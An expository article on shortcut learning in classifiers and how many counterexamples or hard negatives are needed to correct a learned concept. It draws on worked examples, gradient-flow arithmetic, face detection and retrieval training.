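# Narrow negative examples, and how much counterexample data corrects a learned concept

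## What negative examples tell a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Engineers usually build one by collecting examples, labeling each one, and letting a training algorithm search for a rule that reproduces the labels. The rule they hope to get is the concept, such as "this photograph shows a dog" or "this statement is true". Training examples that fall under the concept are positive examples, and the others are negative examples.

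Negative examples are the main evidence of where the concept stops. If they are all of one kind, they mark the boundary on only one side, and many wrong rules fit the examples as well as the right one. A classifier trained on such data can work well for a long time and then fail on the first new kind of negative. The obvious fix is to add some of the inputs it gets wrong, with the correct labels, and train again. How many are needed, and how well the fix holds, varies widely from case to case.

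### Fitting a rule to examples

Most modern classifiers are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training example the network computes an output, and a loss function measures how far that output lies from the label. The training algorithm nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and goes through the examples again and again. Written out, it looks for a function $f$ that makes the average loss small:

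$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, $\ell$ is the loss and $n$ is the number of examples. The concept itself does not appear in this expression. Two functions that give the same outputs on all $n$ examples have the same average loss, however much they disagree on other inputs, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

Engineers hold back a random part of the data as a test set to see how the classifier does on examples it was not trained on. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a wrong rule that happens to fit, because the held-back examples come from the same dataset. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) gives the example of a photographic dataset in which every picture, for training and for testing, was taken outdoors on a sunny day. A model that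 depends on the sunshine will pass a test on those pictures.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. They trained the same kind of model on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The models' scores on ordinary held-out data barely changed, but their results diverged on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. This happened in every application they tried, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health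 records. Since the data were identical from run to run, something other than the data must have determined which rule each model learned.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the same observation to measure how far a problem is from having a unique solution. Its method trains several models to score alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere, and the number of such models is the measure.

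### A dog detector trained against cats

Suppose a team trains a network to detect dogs, using 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of cats. The network does very well on photographs held back from training, but it labels a fox as a dog.

The rule "anything that is not a cat" sorts all 10,000 training photographs correctly, and so do many other rules. The table shows what happens to five of these rules if the team adds one further kind of negative, labelled "not a dog", to the original set.

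| Candidate rule for "dog" | 1,000 more cats | Chairs and cars | Horses and cows | Wolves and foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that is not a cat | still fits | fails | fails | fails |
| Any animal that is not a cat | still fits | still fits | fails | fails |
| Any member of the dog family | still fits | still fits | still fits | fails |
| Anything that is not a cat, a wolf or a fox | still fits | fails | fails | still fits |
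| A dog | still fits | still fits | still fits | still fits |

An example can only eliminate a rule that mislabels it. All five rules label cats correctly, so adding more examples to the cat column, however many, would eliminate none of them.

More cat photographs don't help if they match the existing ones in every respect that a wrong rule might use, and the team usually has no list of those respects. For example, if the team took all its cat photographs indoors and all its dog photographs outdoors, "taken outdoors" is a sixth rule that fits. More photographs of indoor cats would also fit that rule, but a single photograph of a cat in a garden would contradict it.

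Wolves and foxes look like the best negatives to add, since they contradict three of the four wrong rules. But a network can still fit the new labels by extending the fourth rule's list of exceptions, and it will then reject wolves and still accept a chair. Adding chairs as well rules out all four, but "not a cat, a wolf, a fox, a chair or a car" would also fit that dataset, and the list can keep growing with each new kind of negative. A network's inductive bias keeps it from learning such a list. This bias consists of the assumptions built into the network's design and training, which make some rules easier to learn than others.

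### Shortcuts and counterexamples

The property of the input that really determines the correct label is the intended feature: in this case, whatever it is that makes an animal a dog. A property that predicts the label in the training data but is no part of the concept is a shortcut. The absence of a cat is a shortcut, and so is the outdoor background. (Some papers say "spurious feature", "heuristic" or "bias" and mean much the same thing.)

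Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have told them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position. People go by shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places. They add that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this shortcut. It would therefore have learned a different rule from the same training pictures.

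A counterexample is a correctly labelled example on which the shortcut and the intended feature give different answers. Whether an example counts as one therefore depends on which shortcut the network has taken. A star at the top left is a counterexample to the position rule, but it is a counterexample to the pixel-counting rule only if its size is also unusual. A wolf is a counterexample to "not a cat" but not to "not a cat, a wolf or a fox".

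One counterexample may not correct a classifier's rule, even though it proves the rule wrong. Training minimises average error, and if one wolf is added to 10,000 dogs and cats, the rule "not a cat" mislabels the wolf but is still right on more than 99.99% of the set. The network may never correct so small an error, or it may memorise that one photograph and keep the rule. The counterexample rate, which is the share of training examples that are counterexamples, therefore matters. With 5,000 dogs, 4,900 cats and 100 wolves, the rate for the "not a cat" shortcut is 1%.

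Some shortcuts are harder to remove because they are informative. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which was present around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so within that dataset a classifier that uses the ink predicts better than one that looks only at the skin. In the dog detector, the right rule already predicts as well as any other, so counterexamples only have to make the shortcut less accurate. Counterexamples to the ink rule also have to outweigh its initial advantage in accuracy.

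Making the dataset larger doesn't solve the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because the larger set contains the same regularities. Cows mostly stand on grass in a million photographs, just as they do in a thousand. Coverage matters more than size. It is how much of the variety met in use is represented in the training examples, and even a huge collection can have poor coverage. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children make up less than 1% of the roughly 112,000 images in one widely used set of chest X-rays, and of the roughly 377,000 in another. It also notes that systems trained on adults may do poorly on children. A hospital that uses such a system on its children's ward creates a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those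 met in use, and shortcuts tend to stay hidden until a shift exposes them.

### Either class can be too narrow

Calling dogs positive and cats negative is a convention. If the team swaps the labels, it has a cat detector trained with dogs as its only negatives, and the same set of rules fits the same 10,000 photographs. Positives can be too narrow as well. If every dog in the set is a Labrador, the rule "Labrador" fits perfectly and the detector may reject dachshunds. Correcting it takes a positive counterexample, a dachshund labelled "dog". Torralba and Efros (2011) argue in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a race car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family sedan from the side.

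A real case of this arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a dataset of chest X-rays showing COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and healthy lungs. The researchers mapped which parts of the images their model depended on and found that it used the area around the shoulder, which makes no sense for a lung disease. Medical experts recognised signs of a growing skeleton there. All the healthy and viral-pneumonia images were of children, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly older adults, so a model could do well by telling adults from children, whichever group was labelled negative. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that many such models had been trained on one source of only positive images and another of only negative ones. Any systematic difference between the two sources, in equipment or in patients,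 then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

In practice, the negative examples are still usually the source of the problem, because "everything else" is such a large category. Scheirer (2013) quotes a remark by Zhou and Huang, adapted from Tolstoy: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own ..." Palechor (2023), in *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, therefore separates the negative classes, which supply training examples, from the unknown classes, which a system encounters only later. For the dog detector, cats are a negative class and foxes are an unknown class.

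Torralba and Efros measured how much the choice of negatives matters. For each of six image datasets, they trained one detector for cars and another for people, using 100 positives and 1,000 negatives from that dataset alone. They then tested each detector twice on positives from its own dataset, first among that dataset's negatives and then among the same number of negatives drawn from all six. On three of the datasets, scores fell by 15% to 22%. The car detector trained on SUN09, for instance, dropped from 67.6 to 53.8 in average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the true cars rank above everything else. Scores did not drop for detectors trained on ImageNet, a very large and varied collection. Torralba and Efros credit the variety of its negatives, which is plausible, but they did not test this by making those negatives narrower. Scores also held up fairly well on Caltech-101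 and MSRC, and their explanation is that those images were too easy.

They also raise a harder problem that they could not test. Nearly every photograph of a boat contains water, so a boat detector needs many negatives that show rivers, lakes and sea without boats. Finding out how many would be enough would take an enormous amount of labelled data.

### How many, which kinds, and when

A team repairing its dog detector has to decide how many wolf examples to add, what other examples to add, and whether to train a new network or correct the one it has. These decisions are easy to confuse, and a good choice on one can hide a bad choice on another.

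A fixed number of counterexamples is a smaller share of a larger dataset. For example, 100 wolf images are 10% of a set of 1,000 images but 0.01% of a set of a million. A result stated only as "100 counterexamples were enough" therefore doesn't establish whether 100 would be enough in a larger set.

The kind of counterexample affects a detector's test score as well as its training. A common score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a number between 0 and 1 for how well a model separates the positive class from the negative. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive higher than a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score therefore depends on which negatives the test includes. A detector that has learned "not a cat" could reach an AUROC near 1 against cats but only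 0.5 against wolves.

A narrow set of negatives can mislead a probe in the same way. Probes are small classifiers trained on a larger model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. Researchers use them to find out, for example, whether a language model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones.

Reinforcement learning has no labels, but a similar problem arises. A system tries out actions, and training strengthens those that earn reward. If a robot is rewarded for fetching a ball, and the ball is the only red thing in the room, then "fetch the ball" and "fetch the red thing" earn the same reward, and the robot may learn either. Adding a red cushion to the room provides a counterexample, because fetching the cushion earns no reward.

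The timing of counterexamples also matters. Those included from the start compete with the shortcut while the network is still forming its rule. Those added later usually come through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning takes little compute, and for very large models it is often the only practical option. But it starts from a network that already has the shortcut, and a few hundred wolves might replace the rule "not a cat" or might just add an exception to it. The network would classify wolves correctly in both cases, so to tell which happened, the team has to test it on something that was in neither round of training, such as a jackal or a chair.

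## How many counterexamples are needed in principle

In principle, very few counterexamples are needed. Suppose the team with the dog detector could list every rule the detector might have learned and cross off each one that mislabels a photograph. If each counterexample eliminated at least half of the remaining rules, the team could find the right rule among about a thousand after ten counterexamples. Computer scientists proved results of this kind in the 1980s. A neural network doesn't keep such a list, so the number needed depends on how common the counterexamples are, how long training lasts and how easy the shortcut is to learn.

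### Voting among the remaining rules

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes the halving algorithm. The learner starts with a list of $N$ possible rules. For each example, it predicts the label that most rules on the list give. It then sees the correct label and deletes all the rules that gave the other one.

Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the rules were wrong too, so the list shrinks to half its length or less. The true rule never gives a wrong label, so it always stays on the list. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

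$$\log_2 N,$$

which is 10 for a list of 1,024 rules.

The five candidate rules for "dog" in the previous section are a small example of this. Three of them label a fox as a dog, so the majority vote is wrong, and the correct label eliminates all three. The remaining two rules are "a dog" and "anything that is not a cat, a wolf or a fox". They classify a chair differently, so one labeled chair is enough to decide between them.

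A learner that holds only one rule at a time can need far more counterexamples than one that takes a majority vote of the remaining rules. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that propose a rule and receive either a confirmation or a counterexample, meaning any example that the proposed rule mislabels. Suppose there are 1,024 rules, each accepting exactly one string of ten binary digits. The learner proposes a string, and an unhelpful teacher replies with that same string, labelled negative. Each reply eliminates only one rule, so the learner may need $N-1$ counterexamples, or 1,023. A learner that votes on the same list needs just one. Only one rule accepts any given string, so the majority rejects every string, and the learner makes its first mistake on the correct string, which identifies the rule.

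The halving bound holds only if the true rule is on the list. If it isn't, the learner may delete every rule it has. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone points out that someone could show the learner the same example any number of times before moving on to one it gets wrong. A detector that has classified 10,000 cats correctly may still make all the mistakes the bound allows.

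The bound also isn't much use for a network of realistic size. A million weights of 32 bits each have up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the bound allows 32 million mistakes, and no computer could hold the vote over that many settings.

### A teacher who chooses the examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many examples a helpful teacher would need. The teacher knows the true rule and picks labelled examples until no other rule on the list fits them all. For a list of rules $C$, they define the teaching dimension as

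$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}(c)}|T|,$$

where $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every set of examples that only the rule $c$ fits. In words, it is the number of examples that the best teacher needs for the hardest rule on the list.

For a list of $N$ rules, the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule, can be as low as 1 or as high as $N-1$. For example, one list contains a rule that accepts everything and, for each possible input, a rule that accepts everything except that input. The teacher can teach any rule with an exception by showing only that exception. To teach "accept everything", the teacher has to show every input, because each one eliminates only one rival rule. With 1,024 rules, that takes 1,023 examples. Without the "accept everything" rule, the list's teaching dimension drops to 1.

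A voting learner makes at most one mistake on this same list. It accepts everything from the start, so it makes no mistakes if that is the true rule. The learner can therefore be right without any counterexamples, even though showing that no other rule fits takes a thousand examples. The dog detector has the same difficulty if the team must allow for rules with odd exceptions, such as "a dog, unless it is wearing a hat". The team may need only a few examples to correct the detector, but very many to be sure that it is correct.

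### Waiting for counterexamples to turn up

Most teams have no teacher to supply counterexamples and have to find them themselves. In Angluin's substitute, the learner draws labelled examples at random and checks its current rule against each. The first example that the rule mislabels serves as the counterexample. If the rule labels enough examples correctly in a row, the learner accepts it.

If counterexamples make up a share $\alpha$ of the source, the chance that $n$ random examples contain none is

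$$(1-\alpha)^n.$$

If 1% of examples are counterexamples, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of containing none. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 examples to bring that chance down to 5%. Finding ten counterexamples at a rate of 1% takes 1,000 labelled examples on average, and probably more in practice, because a rule that has already been corrected a few times tends to be wrong less often.

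Like a held-out test set, the check covers only inputs from the same source. If a collection contains no wolves, drawing more examples from it will never produce one.

### Why a network needs more than one

Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all networks, adjusts weights slightly rather than deleting rules, so a rare counterexample may change very little. A model with only two weights shows this effect and can be worked out exactly.

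Let $t$ be +1 if a photograph shows a dog and −1 if it doesn't, and let $s$ be +1 if it was taken outdoors and −1 if indoors. The classifier receives the pair $(t, 3s)$ and should output $t$. The factor of 3 makes the background a stronger signal than the animal. In ordinary examples $s$ equals $t$, so dogs are outdoors and everything else is indoors. In a share $\alpha$ of the examples, the counterexamples, $s$ is the opposite of $t$. The classifier computes $at+3bs$ with two weights $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero, and training reduces half the mean squared error:

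$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(at+3bs-t)^2\big].$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it changes the weights at these speeds:

$$\dot a = 1-a-3(1-2\alpha)\,b,\qquad \dot b = 3(1-2\alpha)(1-a)-9b.$$

Without counterexamples ($\alpha=0$), any weights with $a+3b=1$ fit the data perfectly. The correct rule, $(1, 0)$, is one such pair, but $b$ grows three times as fast as $a$, so training stops at $(0.1, 0.3)$, where the error is zero. Most of the change in the weights happens in about 0.1 time units. For a dog indoors, this classifier outputs $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, but the correct output is +1.

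For any rate between zero and 100%, however small, only $(1, 0)$ minimises the loss, and training eventually reaches it. The rate determines how long that takes.

| Counterexample rate | Time until the output for an indoor dog turns positive | Time until it reaches 0.9 | Rate × time until positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never | – |
| 0.1% | 163 | 803 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 16 | 81 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 8.5 | 0.16 |

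The shortcut is in place after about 0.1 units in every row. From then on the ordinary examples have almost no error and hardly move the weights, so the correction depends on the counterexamples. For small rates, the error on the indoor dog after time $T$ is roughly

$$1.8\,e^{-3.6\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,T},$$

and the output turns positive when this falls below 1. Halving the rate therefore doubles the time.

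Suppose training takes one example at a time, with a step size of 0.01. Sixteen time units are then 1,600 steps, and at a counterexample rate of 1%, about 16 of those steps use a counterexample. At 10%, the output turns positive after about 160 steps, so the number of steps that use a counterexample is again about 16. Those steps could all use the same photograph, since this simplified setup contains only two kinds of dog picture.

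At a rate of 1%, the output for the indoor dog first gets worse, falling from 0 to about −0.75, and then begins to climb. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that in a related model, the loss on the minority examples also rises at the start of training if the shortcut's signal is the stronger one. A team that stopped training early might conclude that its counterexamples had done nothing, or had even done harm.

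### Training on the counterexamples alone

The team might already have the faulty classifier, with weights $(0.1, 0.3)$, and decide to fine-tune it only on the examples it gets wrong. Every example is now a counterexample, and progress is fast. As $a$ rises, $b$ falls three times as quickly, and training ends at $(0.28, -0.24)$. The output for an indoor dog is $0.28+0.72=1$, which is correct, but for an outdoor dog it is $0.28-0.72=-0.44$. The classifier has learned the opposite shortcut, that indoor photographs show dogs, and now fails on the ordinary cases it used to get right.

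On the way there, the weights pass through $(0.2, 0)$, where the classifier ignores the background and gets the sign right for every photograph. But its outputs are still too small, and reversing the shortcut is the quickest way to enlarge them on the training examples, so training continues past this point. Stopping between about 0.06 and 0.12 time units would give both kinds of dog the correct sign. To find that window, the team would also have to keep checking ordinary photographs.

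An even mixture of ordinary examples and counterexamples removes the problem. The background then predicts nothing, so its weight shrinks to zero and training leads to $(1, 0)$. The indoor dog's output turns positive after about 0.15 time units, compared with 16 when counterexamples make up 1% of the data. Fine-tuning at 1% after the model has learned the shortcut also takes about 16 units, so having learned the shortcut first adds almost no training time in this example.

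### Simple features first

The factor of 3 represents whatever makes a shortcut easier for a network to learn than the intended feature. If the factor were 1, the output for the indoor dog would be positive from the start for any counterexample rate between zero and 50%. In real networks, the shortcut's advantage often comes from simplicity or from extractability, which is how easily a feature can be read from a network's internal representation. Later experiments on sentence pairs measure extractability. Researchers call the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complex ones simplicity bias.

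Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using that feature alone. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece. A feature whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six. They built datasets in which both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, and trained several types of network on them. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled feature values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones changed nothing. In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

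Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to the number of counterexamples. They blurred the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each seven-band feature still predicted all of them. In effect, 5% of the examples contradicted the simple rule. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, even after the researchers searched over learning rates and other settings. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same amount of data.

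According to the arithmetic of the two-weight example, 5% should have been plenty. The training accuracy probably explains the difference. It was between 98% and nearly 100%, which the simple feature alone cannot account for, so the networks must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not generalise to new data. Presumably they memorised them, which a model with only two weights cannot do. The counterexamples were also mild, since the blurred values all lay close to the boundary, and more blatant ones might have worked better.

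*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes when a network should stop relying on a shortcut. It treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. A shortcut is short, but its exceptions add up as the dataset grows. A more complex rule becomes better once it shortens the list of exceptions by more than the extra length of the rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from feature to feature in the order the theory predicts.

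Suppose, for illustration, that the right rule takes 1,000 bits more to write down than the shortcut. If 1% of examples are counterexamples, recording where the shortcut fails takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the right rule gives the shorter overall description after roughly 12,400 examples, 124 of them counterexamples. At a rate of 10%, the switch comes after about 2,100 examples, about 210 of them counterexamples. On this view, no fixed number of counterexamples works at every rate, and a more complicated concept needs more.

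The training method matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) sets out theoretical results for simple linear networks, in which ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. The two-weight classifier behaves the same way. An idealised version of Muon, a newer method that adjusts the weights differently, learns all the components at the same speed, which might remove the shortcut's head start. However, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the one-at-a-time order returns when Muon computes each step from a small batch of examples, because this adds noise. *To Use or not to Use Muon* also raises the possibility that faster learning comes with more reliance on shortcuts, rather than less.

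### Gradient starvation

In the example without counterexamples, the weight on the animal stopped at 0.1 because the background had already removed all the error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of effect, in which the most frequent features use up the training signal and the network learns rarer features slowly or badly.

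*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the idea for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. This loss shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct label, so once the network uses one feature to classify an example confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to further learning. Formally, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the trained network's response to $j$. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network when the same examples contain two features of different strengths.

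It illustrates the problem using a chess book that marks the best move in every diagram with a red arrow. A network trained on the book will learn to follow the arrows. The book still contains all the information about how to play chess, but the network has no error left that would make it learn it.

If so, changing the training method should improve accuracy with the same counterexamples, and the paper reports a test of this. The task was to tell blond hair from dark in a collection of 162,000 celebrity photographs. Most blond people in the collection are women, and only 1,387 of the photographs, or 0.85%, show blond men. Ordinary training reached 95% accuracy on average but only 40% on the worst subgroup. The researchers then added a penalty that keeps the network's outputs from growing too large, so that even well-classified examples continue to have some influence. Accuracy on the worst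 subgroup rose to 83%, and the average fell to 92%, though the penalty required tuning four settings. Both methods used the same photographs, so the number of counterexamples needed depends partly on the training method.

In a second experiment, starvation can't be the whole explanation. The task was to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and the researchers coloured them so that the colour disagreed with the label in 10% of one part of the training data and 20% of the other. Despite so many counterexamples, a model trained the ordinary way scored only 23.7% on a test in which the colour was usually misleading. But the researchers had also made a quarter of the labels wrong on purpose, so the shape of a digit predicted its label only 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor in the training data, as surgical ink was in the skin-cancer images. With the penalty, accuracy rose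 to 68.4%, although the researchers used the test data to help choose the penalty's strength.

### What two weights leave out

In the two-weight example, the gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so once the shortcut is in place, the error shrinks by a constant fraction per unit of time. With cross-entropy and similar losses, this rate falls because the gradient fades as the network becomes more confident in its labels. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows that under these losses, a network that has learned a strong shortcut can take exponentially long to unlearn it.

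The example also gives the classifier both features ready-made, whereas a real network has to construct them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on data with an intended feature, whether two inputs differ, and a shortcut correlated with it. A single straight boundary can capture the shortcut but not the intended feature. The shortcut eventually suppresses the intended feature, and the main theorem proves that the shortcut always comes to dominate when the correlation is as strong as possible.

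Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, come closest to testing the arithmetic in a real network. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one set of experiments the label was the product of ten of the entries, and the shortcut was the product of four others, which is much easier to learn. They calculated that once a network has learned the shortcut, the push towards the intended feature shrinks by a factor of

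$$4\alpha(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is again the counterexample rate. That is 0.36 at a rate of 10% and 0.04 at 1%. Apart from a constant, it is the same expression that sets the pace in the two-weight example.

Their experiments only partly agreed with the formula, which predicts that training time rises gradually as counterexamples become rarer. Training time barely changed until counterexamples fell below a certain rate, then rose sharply. Even at 1%, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, but they received an endless supply of fresh examples and so had nothing to memorise. When data was limited, slower learning went with worse results.

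The biggest departure from the two-weight example, where the shortcut's weight goes to zero, was that the shortcut could persist after the network had learned the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues found that their networks computed the two features in largely separate groups of neurons, and that the shortcut's group remained. The shortcut did fade when counterexamples made up about 40% of the data, but when they were much rarer it stayed, even with a penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that a network is never infinitely confident in the intended feature, so some reliance on the shortcut still lowers the average loss.

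## Face detectors and search engines: adding false alarms to the training data

Engineers met the problem of narrow negatives in the 1990s, when they began to train programs to find faces in photographs. The negative class, "not a face", covers nearly every patch of nearly every picture, and nobody could list all the kinds of thing it contains. So they ran the partly trained detector on pictures without faces and added its false alarms to the training data as counterexamples. Developers of search engines still use a version of this method.

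### Training a face detector on its mistakes

In *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection* (1994), Sung and Poggio described a detector that moves a 19-by-19-pixel window across a picture and classifies each position as a face or not. They started with about 1,000 mugshots and expected that further training on the misclassified windows would easily correct both false alarms and missed faces.

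Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998), in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, adapted this training procedure for a neural network. They gathered nearly 1,050 faces and made 15 slightly rotated, shifted or resized versions of each. They collected the non-faces during training, in a loop:

1. Generate 1,000 random images and label them "not a face".
2. Train the network on the faces and on all the non-faces collected so far.
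3. Run it on a photograph of scenery without any faces, and collect every window that it classifies as a face.
4. Pick up to 250 of these false alarms at random, add them to the negatives, and return to step 2 with the current weights.

Since the scenery contains no faces, every detection in it is an error, so nobody has to label anything. The 120 scenery photographs contained 146,212,178 windows, counting every position and size. A typical run added about 8,000 of them, or one in 18,000, to the training set.

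Random windows would have been a poor substitute for false alarms. A picture of 320 by 240 pixels contains 246,766 windows, so a detector that correctly rejects 99.9% of non-faces still reports about 250 faces that aren't there. At that error rate, a random sample of 8,000 windows would include only about eight false alarms. The loop can add 250 in a single round, enough to make up a fifth of the negatives after the first round. It also keeps the earlier examples in the training set, which guards against the overshoot that the two-weight classifier showed when it trained on counterexamples alone.

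Engineers now call such examples hard negatives, meaning negatives that the current model mistakes for positives, and they call the search for them hard negative mining.

Rowley and colleagues tested their detector on 130 new pictures containing 507 faces. The version they preferred reported a face only where two networks agreed. It found 86.2% of the faces and gave 23 false alarms, or one per 3.6 million windows. The two networks rarely made the same mistake, because each had started from different weights and gone through the scenery in a different order, and so had collected its own false alarms to train on. Even after thousands of hard negatives, the two networks had not learned the same rule.

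Rowley and colleagues used about 9,000 negatives and report that Sung and Poggio used nearly 47,500. On 23 pictures that both teams used for testing, Rowley's network found slightly more faces for the same number of false alarms. But the two classifiers worked differently, so we can't infer from this comparison how many negatives either of them needed.

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs measured how much a second round of training improved their 2005 pedestrian detector. They first trained it with 12,180 random patches from 1,218 photographs without people, then searched those photographs for false alarms, added them to the training data, and retrained it. Its performance improved by 5% when it was set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 windows. Further rounds made little difference.

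The loop corrects false alarms but not missed faces. When Rowley and colleagues tested their system on a set of portraits, most of the people whose frontal faces it missed were wearing glasses that reflected light into the camera. The training faces included no such glasses, and the networks had learned that eyes are darker than the rest of a face. The researchers also replaced small patches of each image with noise and found that the networks relied on the eyes more than on any other part of the face. To correct this error, the training data would have needed faces with bright reflections over the eyes rather than more scenery.

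### Random and hard negatives in text

Many current search engines use a retriever, a network that converts the query and each passage into a list of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their numbers are to the query's. The negatives are passages that don't answer the query. As with faces, nearly every example is a negative, and a random one is usually easy to reject because it is about a different topic.

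The usual training loss, called InfoNCE, gives such easy negatives almost no influence. For a query $q$, a passage $d^+$ that answers it and a set of negatives $d^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the similarity and $\tau$ is a small constant. Each negative pulls on the network in proportion to its own term in the denominator. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, the answer has a similarity of 0.8, a hard negative 0.7 and a random one 0.1. The hard negative then accounts for 12% of the denominator, and the random one for less than a millionth.

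Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared random with hard negatives on a related task, training a network to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. If a language model answers a question 20 times and the answers disagree, the model is probably unsure, so the disagreement can serve as a warning that its answer is wrong. Ordinary text-comparison networks are bad at detecting such disagreements. One gave an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical, to pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact.

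The researchers trained their network to place two correct answers close together and an incorrect one further away. A random negative was an answer to another question, while a hard negative was a wrong answer to the same question, such as "The capital of France is Madrid" when the correct answer was "The capital of France is Paris". The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, both averaged over 18 combinations of language model and question set and separately for two of the six question sets.

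| Training | All 18 combinations | VizWiz | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.554 |
| Matching pairs only, no negatives | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| Random negatives | 0.705 | 0.697 | 0.618 |
| Hard negatives | 0.759 | 0.741 | 0.741 |

Training without negatives made the network worse on average, presumably because nothing kept answers with different meanings apart. Random negatives raised the average by 0.026 over no training, and hard negatives raised it by another 0.054. But on VizWiz, random negatives left the network slightly worse than no training, and on WebQuestions they did worse than training without negatives. Hoche and colleagues explain that topic alone is often enough to tell apart answers to different questions, so a network trained on random negatives can use topic as a shortcut.

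Hard negatives helped less in retrieval itself. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets, with 15 negatives per query. The negatives were either random passages or mined ones, which were the passages that BM25, an older word-matching formula, ranked highest among those not labelled as answers. Because BM25 chose the mined passages, they were not necessarily ones that the retriever itself got wrong.

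The researchers scored the results by NDCG@10, which is 100 when the first ten results are in the best possible order. The average score was 62.81 with random negatives and 64.65 with mined ones. But with mined negatives, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first ten results fell on three of the four datasets, and its average dropped from 72.72% to 71.70%.

### Negatives that are really positives

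One possible reason for the lost answers is that some of the mined passages were answers themselves. A photograph of scenery contains no faces, so every false alarm in it is a true negative. But nobody has checked every passage in a text collection against every query, so the "negatives" are only passages that haven't been labelled as answers.

Suppose a collection of a million passages contains five answers to a query, and annotators have labelled only one of them. A randomly chosen negative is almost never one of the other four. But a good retriever will rank all four near the top, so if the 15 highest-ranked unlabelled passages are used as negatives, more than a quarter of them are mislabelled. The loss gives these passages the most weight because they are the most similar to the query, so training pushes correct answers down the ranking.

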